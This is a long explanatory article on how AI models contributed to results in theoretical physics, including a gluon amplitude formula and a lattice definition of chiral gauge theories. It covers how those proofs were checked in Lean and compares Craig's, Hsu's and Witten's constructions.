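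The physicists found a gap in this argument. It relies on choosing a reference vector that makes all the gluons' polarisation vectors perpendicular to one another, and this choice fails when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time directions, so the result concerns the theory's mathematical structure more than laboratory collisions. They derived a recursion that determines the amplitudes for any number n of gluons and worked out the cases up to n = 6 by hand. The expression for five gluons has 8 terms, and the one for six has 32. Krohn (2026), in *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs*, reports that they still had not found the general formula after about a year.

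GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified the known cases for a restricted set of momenta, in which one incoming gluon decays into all the others. The 32 terms for six gluons became a product of four brackets. From this pattern, the model guessed a formula for every n:

A(1…n) = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) ∏ₘ (s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)), with m running from 2 to n−1.

Each s is +1 or −1. The first s in each bracket is the sign of an antisymmetric product of two-component vectors that encode the momenta of gluons m and m+1. The second is the sign of the same product for the vector of gluon 1 and the sum of the vectors of gluons 2 to m. Half of each bracket is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the amplitude, apart from standard factors. According to Krohn, the model produced the formula within minutes, and its output described the formula as the "obvious generalization".

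A separate internal OpenAI model proved the formula by showing that, for these momenta, all terms but one drop out of the recursion and the remaining term equals the product. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) says the model worked for roughly 12 hours and arrived at the same formula itself. In Krohn's account, the physicists gave it the formula to prove. Guevara and colleagues write only that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula and the internal model then proved it. They checked the result by hand against the recursion and several other conditions, such as Steven Weinberg's theorem on what happens when one particle's energy goes to zero.

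The physicists posed the problem, found the loophole and computed the examples, one model found the formula, and another proved it. The paper's introduction explains the models' roles, and Kevin Weil signed the paper as an author "on behalf of OpenAI", whereas the company has no share in the authorship of Craig's preprint. In both projects, a physicist with a position at OpenAI brought the problem to the models. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Alexandru Lupsasca had approached the company after ChatGPT took less than half an hour to do calculations that had taken him a long time.

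Craig knew the gluon paper well. OpenAI's February announcement quotes him as an outside physicist calling it "a template for validating LLM-driven insights", with human experts checking what the model produced. His own project followed that template, but its result was much harder to check. Anyone can test the gluon formula against the recursion for a chosen value of n, whereas Craig's result is an existence proof built on long chains of estimates, which no single calculation can confirm. Krohn reports Lupsasca's view that verifying and writing up the results is now harder than solving the physics problem, which applies even more strongly to a 120-page proof.

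People disagreed at the time about how much the gluon result says about AI in physics. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called it "genuinely new" but asked how far the method would generalise. Krohn reports that the particle theorist Zvi Bern found it revolutionary that a machine could produce the ideas, but not the ideas themselves. Within weeks, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) made a first extension to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. According to Krohn, GPT-5.2 Pro constructed those amplitudes using the gluon results and some guidance from the physicists. The graviton problem was still closely related to the original. Craig's measure is less similar, since the model had to develop a construction and control its errors instead of recognising a pattern in finished examples.

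### Astra's record in mathematics and physics

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes software and operates computers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* reported that OpenAI first named the model in a blog post about ten results an internal version had achieved in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said that, at its release, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. One of the two prime-number results published that day shows that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound from 246 to 240.

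Most of this record is in mathematics, which is relevant to Craig's problem because most of the work left after he chose the strategy was proving bounds. OpenAI's release post has much less on physics. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 94.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those questions have known answers, whereas Craig started without a proof that his strategy would work.

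## How the proof was checked

Besides the questions from outside experts, Craig describes three checks in the preprint. Astra formalized the main argument in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof. Astra also tested a similar measure in two dimensions, where a computer can calculate the phases directly. The third check compares the measure with one that Craig derives by a different method.

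### The Lean formalization

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, both written as computer code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or an axiom. A missing case or a reversed inequality makes the check fail. Lean suits Craig's proof because a human reader could easily miss a mistake in its many estimates.

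The formalization has sixteen modules, or code files. They follow the *Mathematical companion*, a document containing the mathematical statements for the SU(5) construction and its restriction to the four Standard Model groups. Craig reports that all sixteen modules compiled without errors or warnings. A separate check of the axioms found only Lean's standard ones, which mathematicians use routinely (the axiom of choice is one). It also found no placeholders. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, but an extra axiom then appears in the list for any theorem that depends on it.

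A replay then passed the stored proofs through the kernel again. This guards against code that inserts a theorem into the compiled files without having the kernel check its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially misleading and recommends a stricter test for them, using a tool called comparator and external checkers that do not rely on Lean's own kernel.

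Craig mentions no external checker in the preprint. Such checkers protect against bugs in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to. The supplement to Craig's preprint includes the source code and software versions, so others can run external checkers themselves.

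The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through more of these tests. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published the results the day the proof was announced, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Problem it can catch | Craig's measure | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Gaps in the written proof | 16 modules pass | 175,187 modules pass |
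| List of axioms | Extra axioms and placeholders | Standard axioms only | Standard axioms only |
| Replay in Lean's kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Pass | Pass |
| External checkers | Bugs in Lean's kernel | None mentioned | Three checkers accept the proof |
| Comparison of statements | Proof of a different theorem | Review by AI agents | Automatic match with a separate statement file |

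Craig's formal statements are therefore proved under what he calls "their recorded assumptions". These assumptions are hypotheses of the theorems, not axioms. For a theorem of the form "if A, then B", Lean verifies that B follows from A, and the list of axioms is the same whether or not anyone has proved A. A reader has to check each theorem's hypotheses as well as the axioms to see how much the formalization establishes.

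The stated scope of the check does not include Craig's extension to other SU(N) theories. For those theories, readers have to rely on the written proof, which reuses most of the SU(5) argument. A specialist could check the changes, such as replacing 5 with N in several bounds, much faster than they could check all the estimates.

### From the formal theorem to the physical claim

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no one can prove it, so the mistake comes to light as soon as someone tries.

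A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is harder to notice, because the weaker theorem is true and usually easier to prove. The locality bound on Craig's measure current, C e^(−λd) for a link at distance d, is a good example, because one could formalize it in two ways:

- **Strong version:** there are positive numbers C and λ such that the bound holds on every lattice.
- **Weak version:** for every lattice, there are positive numbers C and λ such that the bound holds.

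The weak version hardly restricts the current. Let d be the largest separation along any axis, which is at most 16 on a periodic lattice with 32 sites in each direction. Suppose a current responds with strength 1 to every link, however far away. With λ = 1 and C = e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, the bound never falls below 1, so this current counts as "local". On a lattice with 64 sites in each direction, C = e³² has the same effect. A formal proof of the weak version would be correct, but it would not rule out action at a distance.

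Craig's written theorem is the strong version, and its rate λ is also the same for every connected component of the space of gauge fields and for any number of derivatives. Readers of the Lean code should check that the formal theorem also puts "there are" before "every lattice".

Craig chooses the admissibility limit ε independently of the number L of lattice sites in each direction. If ε shrank with L, say as 1/L², the largest allowed field strength in a box of fixed physical size would stay the same however fine the lattice became. Near the continuum limit, as Witten explains, typical plaquettes differ from the identity by an amount of order g, the coupling at the scale of the lattice spacing. That coupling falls only logarithmically, much more slowly than 1/L², so such an ε would eventually exclude almost all the fields that matter.

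Craig's ε may be extremely small. In one step of reconstructing the smooth gauge field, the estimates require 630ε to stay below 1/8, so ε must be less than about 1/5,000. The final threshold is smaller by another factor of 4N, which is 20 for SU(5). Better estimates could probably raise this threshold, and Craig lists finding the best numerical bounds as future work.

AI agents reviewed whether the Lean code matches the *Mathematical companion*, including its assumptions. It remains to check that the companion matches the preprint and that the preprint's definitions describe the intended physics. Lattice theorists are well placed to judge the physics because the overlap operator, the chiral projector and Lüscher's conditions were standard long before Craig's work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee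 of physicists has taken on the comparison with standard definitions for that proof.

The success of a long formal proof is also some evidence that its definitions are right. Xena makes this point about an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no one is known to have checked in full. The same is true of some of Craig's definitions. If the code had the wrong sign in the chiral projector, D would no longer take allowed fermions to the states that pair with allowed antifermions, and later proofs would fail. But a locality bound that was too weak would break a later proof only if that proof needed the stronger bound.

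By Xena's count, the paper and the Lean code have different main theorems in about 38 of the 290 results with code in OpenAI's large October release of mathematics papers. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the main theorems matched.

### The two-dimensional test

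Craig points out that much more can go wrong in physics than faulty inference from agreed definitions. The supplement *A two-dimensional chiral SU(5) measure* therefore tests the method on a smaller theory. It carries out a comparable construction on an explicit set of admissible fields and, for specified examples, compares directly calculated currents with the response to gauge transformations and with the phases of complete fermion determinants.

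This kind of comparison obtains the same phase in two ways. The current gives the measure's response to a small change in the links, and the determinants before and after the change give the fermion operator's response. If the change is only a new choice of axes, the two contributions must cancel. If the current had the wrong sign, they would add up to twice the anomaly. The test can expose mistakes in signs, factors of two and conventions, including mistakes that a formal proof would miss because its definitions contain them too.

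The calculation is far easier in two dimensions than in four. For 15 colour components on an 8×8 lattice, the fermion operator is a matrix with 1,920 rows, since a two-dimensional fermion has two spin components. A laptop can compute its determinant in seconds. On a four-dimensional lattice with 8 sites in each direction, the matrix has 245,760 rows, and storing all its entries would take about a terabyte. Each refinement in two dimensions also multiplies the number of sites by 9 instead of 81.

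But the smaller theory leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. In two dimensions, as in Neuberger's example, the anomaly depends on squared charges. These cannot cancel among fermions of the same handedness, so a left-handed **10** ⊕ **5̄** would be anomalous. A consistent theory also needs right-handed fermions. For example, a left-handed **10** and three right-handed **5**s would work because the squared charges under g₂ add up to 6 for each handedness. The test therefore cannot check the cancellation of cubed charges on which convergence in four dimensions depends. SU(5) also has no instantons in two dimensions, so the test does not cover sectors where the numbers of allowed fermion and antifermion states differ.

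In the preprint, Craig does not give the lattice sizes or say how closely the currents and phases agreed. The check would be stronger if they matched to twelve digits rather than three, and if the examples included gauge fields near the edge of the admissible set.

### A second derivation

Craig considers agreement between different derivations "perhaps the most convincing check" in theoretical physics. His main proof goes from the current to the measure, and the second derivation works in the opposite order. It builds the measure directly from a simple reference state, using auxiliary local choices, and averages the phase corrections these choices require.

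The earlier 2×2 example shows how a reference state can fix a phase. The allowed vector was v(t) = (cos(θ/2), e^(it) sin(θ/2)), up to a phase. Requiring its inner product with the fixed vector (1, 0) to be positive gives exactly this v(t), except at a tilt of θ = 180 degrees, where the inner product is zero. A single reference state may therefore not work for every gauge field, and the phase it gives need not be gauge-invariant.

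The two derivations lead to measures that agree up to "exponentially local counterterms". To see what this means, let s(U) be the first measure and suppose that the second is

s′(U) = e^(iΛ(U)) s(U),

where Λ is a smooth, real and gauge-invariant function of the links. The measure terms are then related by

𝔏′_η = 𝔏_η − δ_ηΛ.

The changes in Λ add up to zero around any closed loop, so both measures give the same phase. A change of axes leaves Λ unchanged, so both currents also have the same divergence. Lüscher's conditions therefore allow both measures, provided Λ is also local.

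In the path integral, the extra factor e^(iΛ) has the same effect as subtracting iΛ from the action. Such an added term is called a counterterm. It is exponentially local if Λ is a sum of contributions from individual sites, each of which depends on other links by an amount that falls exponentially with their distance from the site. Lattice theorists have a similar freedom in choosing an action for gluons, since they can add products of links around 1×2 rectangles to Wilson's plaquette action and still expect the same continuum theory after adjusting the action's parameters.

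The locality of Λ is therefore the important part of the result. If Λ contained products of field strengths at widely separated points, the two measures would describe different physics, even if both were gauge-invariant. An error in one derivation would probably make Λ nonlocal or break gauge invariance. But the comparison could miss a mistake in a definition that both derivations use, such as that of the chiral projector. Craig only briefly outlines the second derivation in the section on verification and does not list it as part of the Lean formalization.

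### What specialists have said

Human reviewers can notice problems that a proof checker would not detect, such as a missing physical requirement or a conflict with known results. According to Newsroom America, Craig thinks that questions from Golterman, Kronfeld and Shamir helped build confidence in the result. He also expects that experts will need to discuss whether the measure has all the properties it should have, which would remain an open question even if every step of the proof were correct.

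Witten, who was not part of the project, writes that Craig "overcame the difficulties" of extending Lüscher's construction to nonabelian theories. In his introduction, he explains Craig's strategy but does not go through the estimates. He observes that part of the construction amounts to new proofs, from first principles, of facts about chiral fermions in continuous spacetime. Theorists already knew that the phase is well defined there for anomaly-free theories such as the Standard Model, so specialists would expect Craig's result about closed loops. Existing theory gave much less guidance on whether the lattice current would be smooth and local for rough gauge fields, so the Lean proof matters most for those estimates.

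As of early December 2026, no specialist appears to have reported an error in Craig's proof. Readers did find problems in other AI-generated work that autumn. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code.

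## Hsu's and Witten's versions with continuum fermions

Craig begins with fermions on a lattice and uses finer and finer lattices to fix their phase. Two papers that followed within weeks, one by Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University and one by Witten, instead define the fermions in continuous spacetime from the start. Both keep the gauge field on the links of a finite lattice and, like Craig, fill in each admissible field to get a smooth one on continuous spacetime. The fermions couple to this smooth field through the ordinary Dirac equation. Hsu's paper appeared while Witten was writing his own, and Hsu's revision of 6 November discusses a draft that Witten had shared.

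For gauge fields without instantons, the path integral in Witten's version is

Z = ∫ ∏ dU e^(−S) |det D₊| exp(−iπη).

The integral is over the link matrices of admissible fields, S is the lattice action of the gauge field, and D₊ is the continuum Dirac operator for fermions of one handedness. The last two factors are the absolute value and the phase of the fermion integral.

The Dirac equation keeps its derivative instead of replacing it with a difference between neighbouring sites, so doublers do not arise. Handedness is defined as usual by the ordinary γ₅ and does not depend on the gauge field. But there are infinitely many fermion modes for every gauge field, so the determinant needs its own regularisation. The number of link variables is still finite, so once the fermion factor has a definite value for each gauge field, only an ordinary finite-dimensional integral remains.

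### The proposals of the 1990s

Flume and Wyler used this idea in 1982 for the Schwinger model, electromagnetism in two dimensions. Interest grew after 1994, when 't Hooft's *Lattice Regularization of Gauge Theories Without Loss of Chiral Symmetry* applied it to four-dimensional gauge theories. He filled in the gauge field across squares, then cubes, then hypercubes, each time choosing the solution of the field equations with the smallest action. He made the fermion determinant finite with Pauli–Villars regulators. These are very heavy extra fermions, some of which enter with the opposite sign and cancel the divergent contributions of the others. He let their masses go to infinity before integrating over the links.

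In this scheme the determinant sometimes jumps. 't Hooft describes an instanton that initially spans many sites and slowly shrinks. By the time it fits inside a single hypercube, the links around it are close to the identity again, and the smoothest way to fill them in contains no instanton. At some point before then, two solutions have equal action and the rule switches from one to the other, so the filled-in field jumps even though the links change continuously. 't Hooft regarded this as a harmless lattice artefact. The admissibility condition in the 2026 papers excludes the fields where this switch could happen.

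Andreas Kronfeld, who three decades later commented on Craig's manuscript, had a different objection. Kronfeld (1995), in *Chiral Fermions Coupled to Lattice Gauge Fields*, pointed out that 't Hooft's regulators break the gauge symmetry of a chiral theory until their masses are infinite. One must therefore take the limit for each gauge field separately. But physicists adjust the coupling to keep the particle masses fixed, and those masses are averages over all gauge fields. Kronfeld, in *Desperately Seeking Chiral Fermions*, repeated the point. (The title recalls a remark by the lattice theorist Jan Smit, who had called continuum fermions a desperate method because they have infinitely many degrees of freedom.)

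Kronfeld's own version kept only the lowest N modes of the Dirac operator, with N about as large as the number of fermion variables on an ordinary lattice. With this cutoff, the absolute value of the determinant changes under gauge transformations, but he calculated the counterterms that cancel this change. But for a lone SU(2) doublet, the fermion weight in this version is always positive, so the SU(2) anomaly does not show up. Kronfeld did not consider this serious, since one can recognise such a theory in advance and discard it.

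In the same year, Hsu's *Regularization of Chiral Gauge Theories* treated the absolute value and the phase separately. Adding a mirror copy of the fermions with complex-conjugate charges makes the full determinant |det D₊|², whose square root gives the absolute value unambiguously. For the phase, Hsu took N eigenfunctions of the Dirac operator in the given gauge field and N for a free fermion, and used the determinants of the matrices of their inner products. He followed the eigenvalues continuously from zero gauge field, which reveals the sign change of the SU(2) anomaly. He also showed that reflecting a gauge field in one coordinate reverses the phase, so the full partition function is real. But he did not prove that the phase converges as N grows, or that it equals the eta-invariant.

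Other proposals differed mainly in how they interpolated the gauge field. According to Hsu, Istvan Montvay's method for U(1) theories uses the Fourier coefficients of the lattice potential to define a perfectly smooth continuum potential. Pilar Hernández and Raman Sundrum, in *A Lattice Construction of Chiral Gauge Theories*, put the fermions on a second lattice, with a spacing f much smaller than the spacing b of the gauge field. Removing the doublers breaks gauge invariance on the fermion lattice. *Lattice Gauge Field Interpolation for Chiral Gauge Theories* explains that interpolating the fine lattice's links from the coarse one is crucial because it keeps the violations of gauge invariance under control as f goes to zero. According to *A Wilson-Yukawa model with undoubled chiral fermions in 2D*, the gauge fields have momenta up to about 1/b, while the fermions have momenta up to 1/f.

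Tests in two dimensions gave mixed results. In *Lattice Fermions Coupled to Interpolated Gauge Fields*, the vector-like Schwinger model kept its chiral symmetry and had a continuum limit. *Lattice Chiral Schwinger Model* reports that the chiral version's action was not gauge-invariant even when the anomalies cancelled, and that a local counterterm was needed to restore gauge invariance.

So two things were missing. One was a way of filling in nonabelian fields that was smooth, gauge-covariant and free of jumps for every field in the path integral. The review *Lattice Chiral Fermions* notes that the filled-in field was undefined when some links equalled −1. The other was an exactly gauge-invariant phase that also captured global anomalies and worked when instantons were present. The mathematicians Xianzhe Dai and Daniel Freed had published the relevant theorem in 1994, but Witten considers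 his 2019 paper with Kazuya Yonekura the fullest physical justification of the formula.

### The eta-invariant

The eta-invariant measures how unevenly the eigenvalues λ of an operator are spread around zero. One would like to count the positive eigenvalues and subtract the negative ones, but there are infinitely many of each. Witten therefore gives large eigenvalues less weight and removes this damping at the end:

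η = lim Σ e^(−ε|λ|) sign(λ), as ε → 0.

A particle on a circle of length 2π is a simple example. Suppose that its wave function acquires a phase e^(2πia) in going once around, with 0 < a < 1. The operator −i d/dx then has the eigenvalues n + a, where n is any whole number. The positive ones are a, 1 + a, 2 + a and so on, and the negative ones have the sizes 1 − a, 2 − a and so on. Both sums are geometric series, and their difference is

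(e^(−εa) − e^(−ε(1−a))) / (1 − e^(−ε)).

For small ε the numerator is close to ε(1 − 2a) and the denominator to ε, so η = 1 − 2a. At a = 1/2 the eigenvalues come in pairs ±1/2, ±3/2, … and cancel. For smaller a, each positive eigenvalue is closer to zero than its negative counterpart, so it contributes slightly more.

Witten's normalisation gives the same answer here. It differs from the original one of Michael Atiyah, Vijay Patodi and Isadore Singer only if some eigenvalues are zero, because they left these out, whereas Witten counts each as +1. (Their ξ is half of Witten's η, so the phase in terms of ξ is exp(−2πiξ).) The circle also shows why zero eigenvalues should count. When a passes through zero, an eigenvalue changes sign and η jumps from −1 to 1, but the phase exp(−iπη) = −e^(2πia) passes smoothly through −1. At a = 0, Witten's η is 1, which gives the correct phase of −1, while the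 original definition gives η = 0 and a phase of +1.

### A chiral fermion at the edge of five dimensions

Witten uses a five-dimensional space Y, whose boundary is the four-dimensional spacetime W, to get the phase of a chiral fermion. For example, if W is a torus, filling in one of its four circles to make a disc gives a five-dimensional space with boundary W. The gauge field must extend smoothly from W into Y.

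Witten puts a fermion with mass m on Y, with the same gauge charges as the chiral fermions. In five dimensions there is no handedness, so a mass term does not break gauge invariance. He then imposes a boundary condition that sets half the spin components to zero on W. If m is negative, the Dirac equation has solutions of the form

Ψ = χ e^(|m|τ),

where τ is zero on the boundary and negative inside. These solutions are concentrated near W, and there χ obeys the four-dimensional Dirac equation for a massless fermion of a single handedness. Domain-wall fermions, the forerunners of the overlap operator, use the same mechanism on a five-dimensional lattice.

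Now let |m| grow until it reaches the mass M of a Pauli–Villars regulator. The fermion integral on Y splits into two factors. One depends only on the boundary and equals |det D₊|. The other comes from the interior, with a boundary condition due to Atiyah, Patodi and Singer that makes the eigenvalues λ of the five-dimensional Dirac operator real. Each eigenvalue contributes

(−iλ + m) / (−iλ + M).

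At m = M this ratio is 1. As m falls to −M, the numerator crosses the complex plane below the origin if λ is positive and above it if λ is negative. Its phase therefore changes by −π or +π, provided that |λ| is much smaller than M. For eigenvalues far above M it hardly changes, and this supplies the damping in the sum of signs. At m = −M every ratio has absolute value 1, so the interior contributes exp(−iπη) and the complete result is

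|det D₊| exp(−iπη).

The phase can take any value because the regularised sum over infinitely many eigenvalues can be any real number. For the circle, the sum is 1 − 2a. A finite number of eigenvalues could only give a phase of +1 or −1.

The regulator in this derivation acts on a five-dimensional fermion that can have a mass, so gauge invariance holds for every value of M and Kronfeld's complaint about broken gauge symmetry does not apply. The result is also smooth where D₊ acquires a zero mode. Its absolute value has a kink there and its phase jumps, but their product is smooth, just as a complex number re^(iθ) can pass smoothly through the origin even though r and θ do not vary smoothly there.

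### Why the phase does not depend on the extension

Another space Y′ with the same boundary, or another extension of the gauge field, might give a different phase. To compare the two, one reverses the orientation of Y′ and glues it to Y along W. This produces a closed five-dimensional space X, and by the theorem of Dai and Freed the ratio of the two fermion integrals is exp(−iπη) for X. The phase is therefore independent of the extension if

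exp(−iπη) = 1 for every closed X.

Witten shows that the condition is also necessary. If some X violates it, we can take a small sphere in X as spacetime. The inside and outside of the sphere are both possible choices of Y, and they give different phases.

The circle is a one-dimensional model of this condition. Suppose that N fermions with whole-number charges e share the same gauge field, so that their eigenvalues are n + ea. Their phases multiply to

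(−1)^N e^(2πia Σe).

If the charges do not sum to zero, the phase varies with the gauge field, as with an ordinary gauge anomaly. If they do sum to zero but N is odd, a constant sign of −1 remains. This corresponds to a global anomaly, which cannot be detected through small changes of the gauge field.

In five dimensions, small changes of the gauge field change η in proportion to the coefficients d^{abc} of the cubic gauge anomaly. (On a curved spacetime there is also a contribution from the sum of the charges.) If these anomalies cancel, exp(−iπη) can depend only on the topology of X and its gauge field. When X is itself the boundary of a six-dimensional space, the index theorem of Atiyah, Patodi and Singer reduces to

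index = −η/2.

The index is a whole number, so η is even and the phase is 1. That leaves only the spaces that are not boundaries. For SU(2) there is essentially one, a four-dimensional sphere times a circle, with one instanton on the sphere. A single doublet has one zero mode there, so the phase is −1, which is the SU(2) anomaly. For SU(5), Hsu cites a result that every closed five-dimensional space with a gauge field is a boundary, so there is no global anomaly. The Standard Model's fermions form a representation of SU(5), so they have none either.

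### Fields with instantons

If the gauge field on W has a nonzero instanton number n, there is no Y, because the total instanton number of a boundary is always zero. Witten therefore adds n orientation-reversed copies of a reference spacetime that contains one instanton. The total instanton number is then zero, and W and the copies together can be the boundary of a five-dimensional space. The fermion integral on separate spacetimes is the product of the individual integrals, so the formula gives the phase on W relative to the reference. The phase of the reference remains free and corresponds to the theta angle.

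Witten needs a second change because a net surplus of zero modes makes det D₊ vanish. He calculates the average of a product of fermion fields with exactly one field for each zero mode. The result contains the determinant over the nonzero modes, the factor exp(−iπη), and the wave functions of the zero modes at the positions of the fields. All other averages follow from this one and the fermion propagator.

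In the Standard Model, an instanton of the weak force has one zero mode for each of the 12 doublets in the three generations. Hsu works out the process this allows, in which three quarks and one lepton appear from each generation, and the baryon and lepton numbers each increase by three.

### The Higgs field and fermion masses

The formula so far describes massless fermions. In the Standard Model, quarks and charged leptons get their masses from the Higgs field Φ through Yukawa couplings, which set how strongly each fermion interacts with Φ. Hsu's main addition is a treatment of these couplings.

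Hsu puts a Higgs doublet on every lattice site and extends it smoothly to continuous spacetime, using the local colour axes of Craig's reconstructed connection. He again treats the massless fermions with determinant lines, but now those of the continuum Dirac operator. When the anomalies cancel, carrying a phase from one gauge field to another gives the same result along every path. The fermion integral is then an ordinary complex number, and its relative phases match those in Witten's formula if the conventions agree.

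His Theorem 1 states that the path integral without Yukawa couplings is finite and exactly gauge-invariant. The proof is short once the fermion factor is known to vary continuously. The link matrices form a bounded set, a smooth cutoff keeps the gauge fields away from the edge of the admissible region, and another cutoff limits the size of the Higgs field. A continuous function on such a closed, bounded set has a maximum, so its integral is finite.

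Theorem 2 extends this to averages of fermion fields, as long as one spreads each field over a small region instead of placing it at a point. Zero modes cause no trouble, because the propagator always appears multiplied by the determinant. For the matrix diag(x, 1), for example, the determinant is x and the first entry of the inverse is 1/x, so their product remains 1 as x goes to 0.

Yukawa couplings bring new divergences. Consider a closed fermion loop that meets the Higgs field n times. It contains n propagators, each of which falls off as 1/p at large momentum p, so the loop behaves like

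∫ d⁴p p^(−n),

which grows as the power 4 − n of the momentum cutoff. Loops with five or more Higgs insertions converge. Odd numbers drop out of the vacuum weight because the gauge transformation diag(1, 1, 1, −1, −1) leaves every link unchanged but reverses the sign of the Higgs field. That leaves n = 2 and n = 4. The divergent terms have the forms Φ†Φ, |DΦ|² and (Φ†Φ)², which are the mass, kinetic and self-interaction terms that the Higgs action contains anyway. One can therefore absorb the divergences into its parameters.

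Hsu makes the loops finite before subtracting anything by placing a filter on each side of every Yukawa vertex. The filter keeps the low modes of the massless Dirac operator and removes those above a cutoff Λ. It preserves gauge invariance because it sorts modes by eigenvalues that do not depend on the choice of gauge. The massless propagator keeps all its modes, so the anomalies and the surplus of zero modes do not change. Only finitely many modes pass the filter, so the Yukawa interaction changes the massless fermion integral by an ordinary finite determinant.

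A loop with two Higgs insertions illustrates the subtraction. For a constant Higgs field, its coefficient is

(Λ²/8π²) ∫ f(u)⁴ du − σ²/8π²,

where f is the shape of the filter and σ is a small fixed mass inside it. The fourth power arises because each of the two vertices has two filters. The subtraction removes the term with Λ², and a further finite adjustment removes the one with σ², which is only a product of the method and says nothing about the mass of the Higgs particle.

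Theorem 3 proves that a gauge-invariant weight exists for Yukawa couplings of any finite strength, but it allows too many such weights. For example, one could multiply the weight by a phase that links distant parts of spacetime and still satisfy the theorem. Theorem 4 concerns the particular weight that the filter defines, with the lattice, its spacing, the volume, both cutoffs on the gauge and Higgs fields, and the subtraction rules held fixed. It shows that this weight has a finite limit as Λ goes to infinity. The limit is gauge-invariant, does not depend on f or σ, and has a finite integral over all gauge and Higgs fields.

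The convergence is also uniform over these fields, so removing Λ before or after the integral gives the same result. This answers Kronfeld's objection at a fixed lattice spacing, but Hsu does not claim that the estimates hold as the spacing goes to zero. He also leaves out Majorana masses, neutrino masses that would violate lepton number. The theta angles and the complex phases of the Yukawa couplings remain inputs, as in the usual Standard Model.

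Hsu used AI extensively and describes the technical details of the appendices as "entirely AI-led". GPT Astra produced most of these details, and Hsu had Claude and other models verify them. The appendices contain the estimates that control the limit of infinite Λ, so confidence in Theorem 4 depends heavily on this AI-led work. Theorem 1 relies more on established results about continuum fermions and on Craig's reconstructed connection.

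### Three definitions side by side

| | Craig | Hsu | Witten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermions | Overlap fermions on a lattice | Continuum fermions | Continuum fermions |
| Source of the phase | Comparison of finer and finer lattices | Transport between determinant lines | Eta-invariant in five dimensions |
| Theories | Standard Model with any of its four groups, and other theories that pass the cubic and pairing tests | Standard Model with the ℤ₆ quotient, including Yukawa couplings | Any compact gauge group with anomaly-free fermions, in any dimension |
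| Spacetime | Flat four-dimensional torus | Flat four-dimensional torus | Any compact space on which fermions can exist |
| Taken from Craig | – | The reconstructed connection | The use of filled-in gauge fields, with a different way of filling them in |

Hsu depends on Craig most directly, because he uses the smooth gauge fields that Craig constructs. But he needs only the plaquette limit for that construction, not the stricter limit that controls the overlap measure. Craig's smooth field reproduces the original links only approximately, which is enough for Hsu because his fermions couple to that field rather than directly to the links. Witten instead extends 't Hooft's cell-by-cell method and reproduces the links exactly.

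The wider choice of spacetimes matters because gravity exists, and a consistent theory of matter should also make sense on a curved spacetime. To allow for curved spacetimes, Witten replaces the hypercubes with simplices, the four-dimensional relatives of triangles. Subdividing the simplices repeatedly could make them ever flatter and spoil the continuum limit. He avoids this with a 1942 method that produces at most 12 shapes from each original simplex, however fine the lattice becomes.

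Craig's construction is narrower in scope, but it has a finite number of fermion variables on each lattice and comes with a proof that the measure current is local in the original links. Hsu states that he has not shown the corresponding property for his complete fermion weight.

Witten credits Craig with solving the problem and presents his own paper as a variant of Craig's algorithm. He thinks it "very likely" that modest extensions of Craig's and Hsu's arguments would also cover the additional theories and spacetimes. He says the main novelty of his paper is "possibly" a more precise description of the fermion phase and its anomalies. Because his version combines filled-in gauge fields with known facts about continuum fermions, it also gives specialists a reason to accept, without first checking Craig's long estimates, that a gauge-invariant lattice definition of the Standard Model exists.

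## Whether the definitions agree and whether the phase can be computed

Craig's construction and the formulas of Hsu and Witten each assign a fermion weight to a lattice gauge field. This weight is a complex number, the value of the fermion integral for that field. The two weights generally differ at a fixed lattice spacing, but they describe the same continuum physics if they differ only by local counterterms once the spacing is small. Physicists have proved that this condition holds for smooth gauge fields. The question is open for fields that are rough at the scale of the lattice spacing, which make up most of the fields in the path integral.

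### Comparing the weights on smooth fields

Equal phases around closed loops do not settle the matter. As with Craig's two derivations, the weights could still differ by a phase factor that leaves every loop unchanged, and that factor might be nonlocal. A proof therefore has to compare how each weight W responds to a small change in the gauge field:

δ log W = δ log |W| + i δ(phase of W).

Hsu made the first such comparison, without Yukawa couplings or instantons. He starts with a smooth gauge field A on a continuous torus, weak enough that an expansion in powers of A converges. He computes the link matrices for a lattice of spacing a, and then the overlap weight from them. As a goes to zero, the response of the overlap weight agrees with that of the continuum weight at A, up to local counterterms, which he did not calculate. But Hsu's own definition uses the reconstructed connection instead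 of A, and to replace A with it he had to assume a bound on how the reconstructed connection changes with A.

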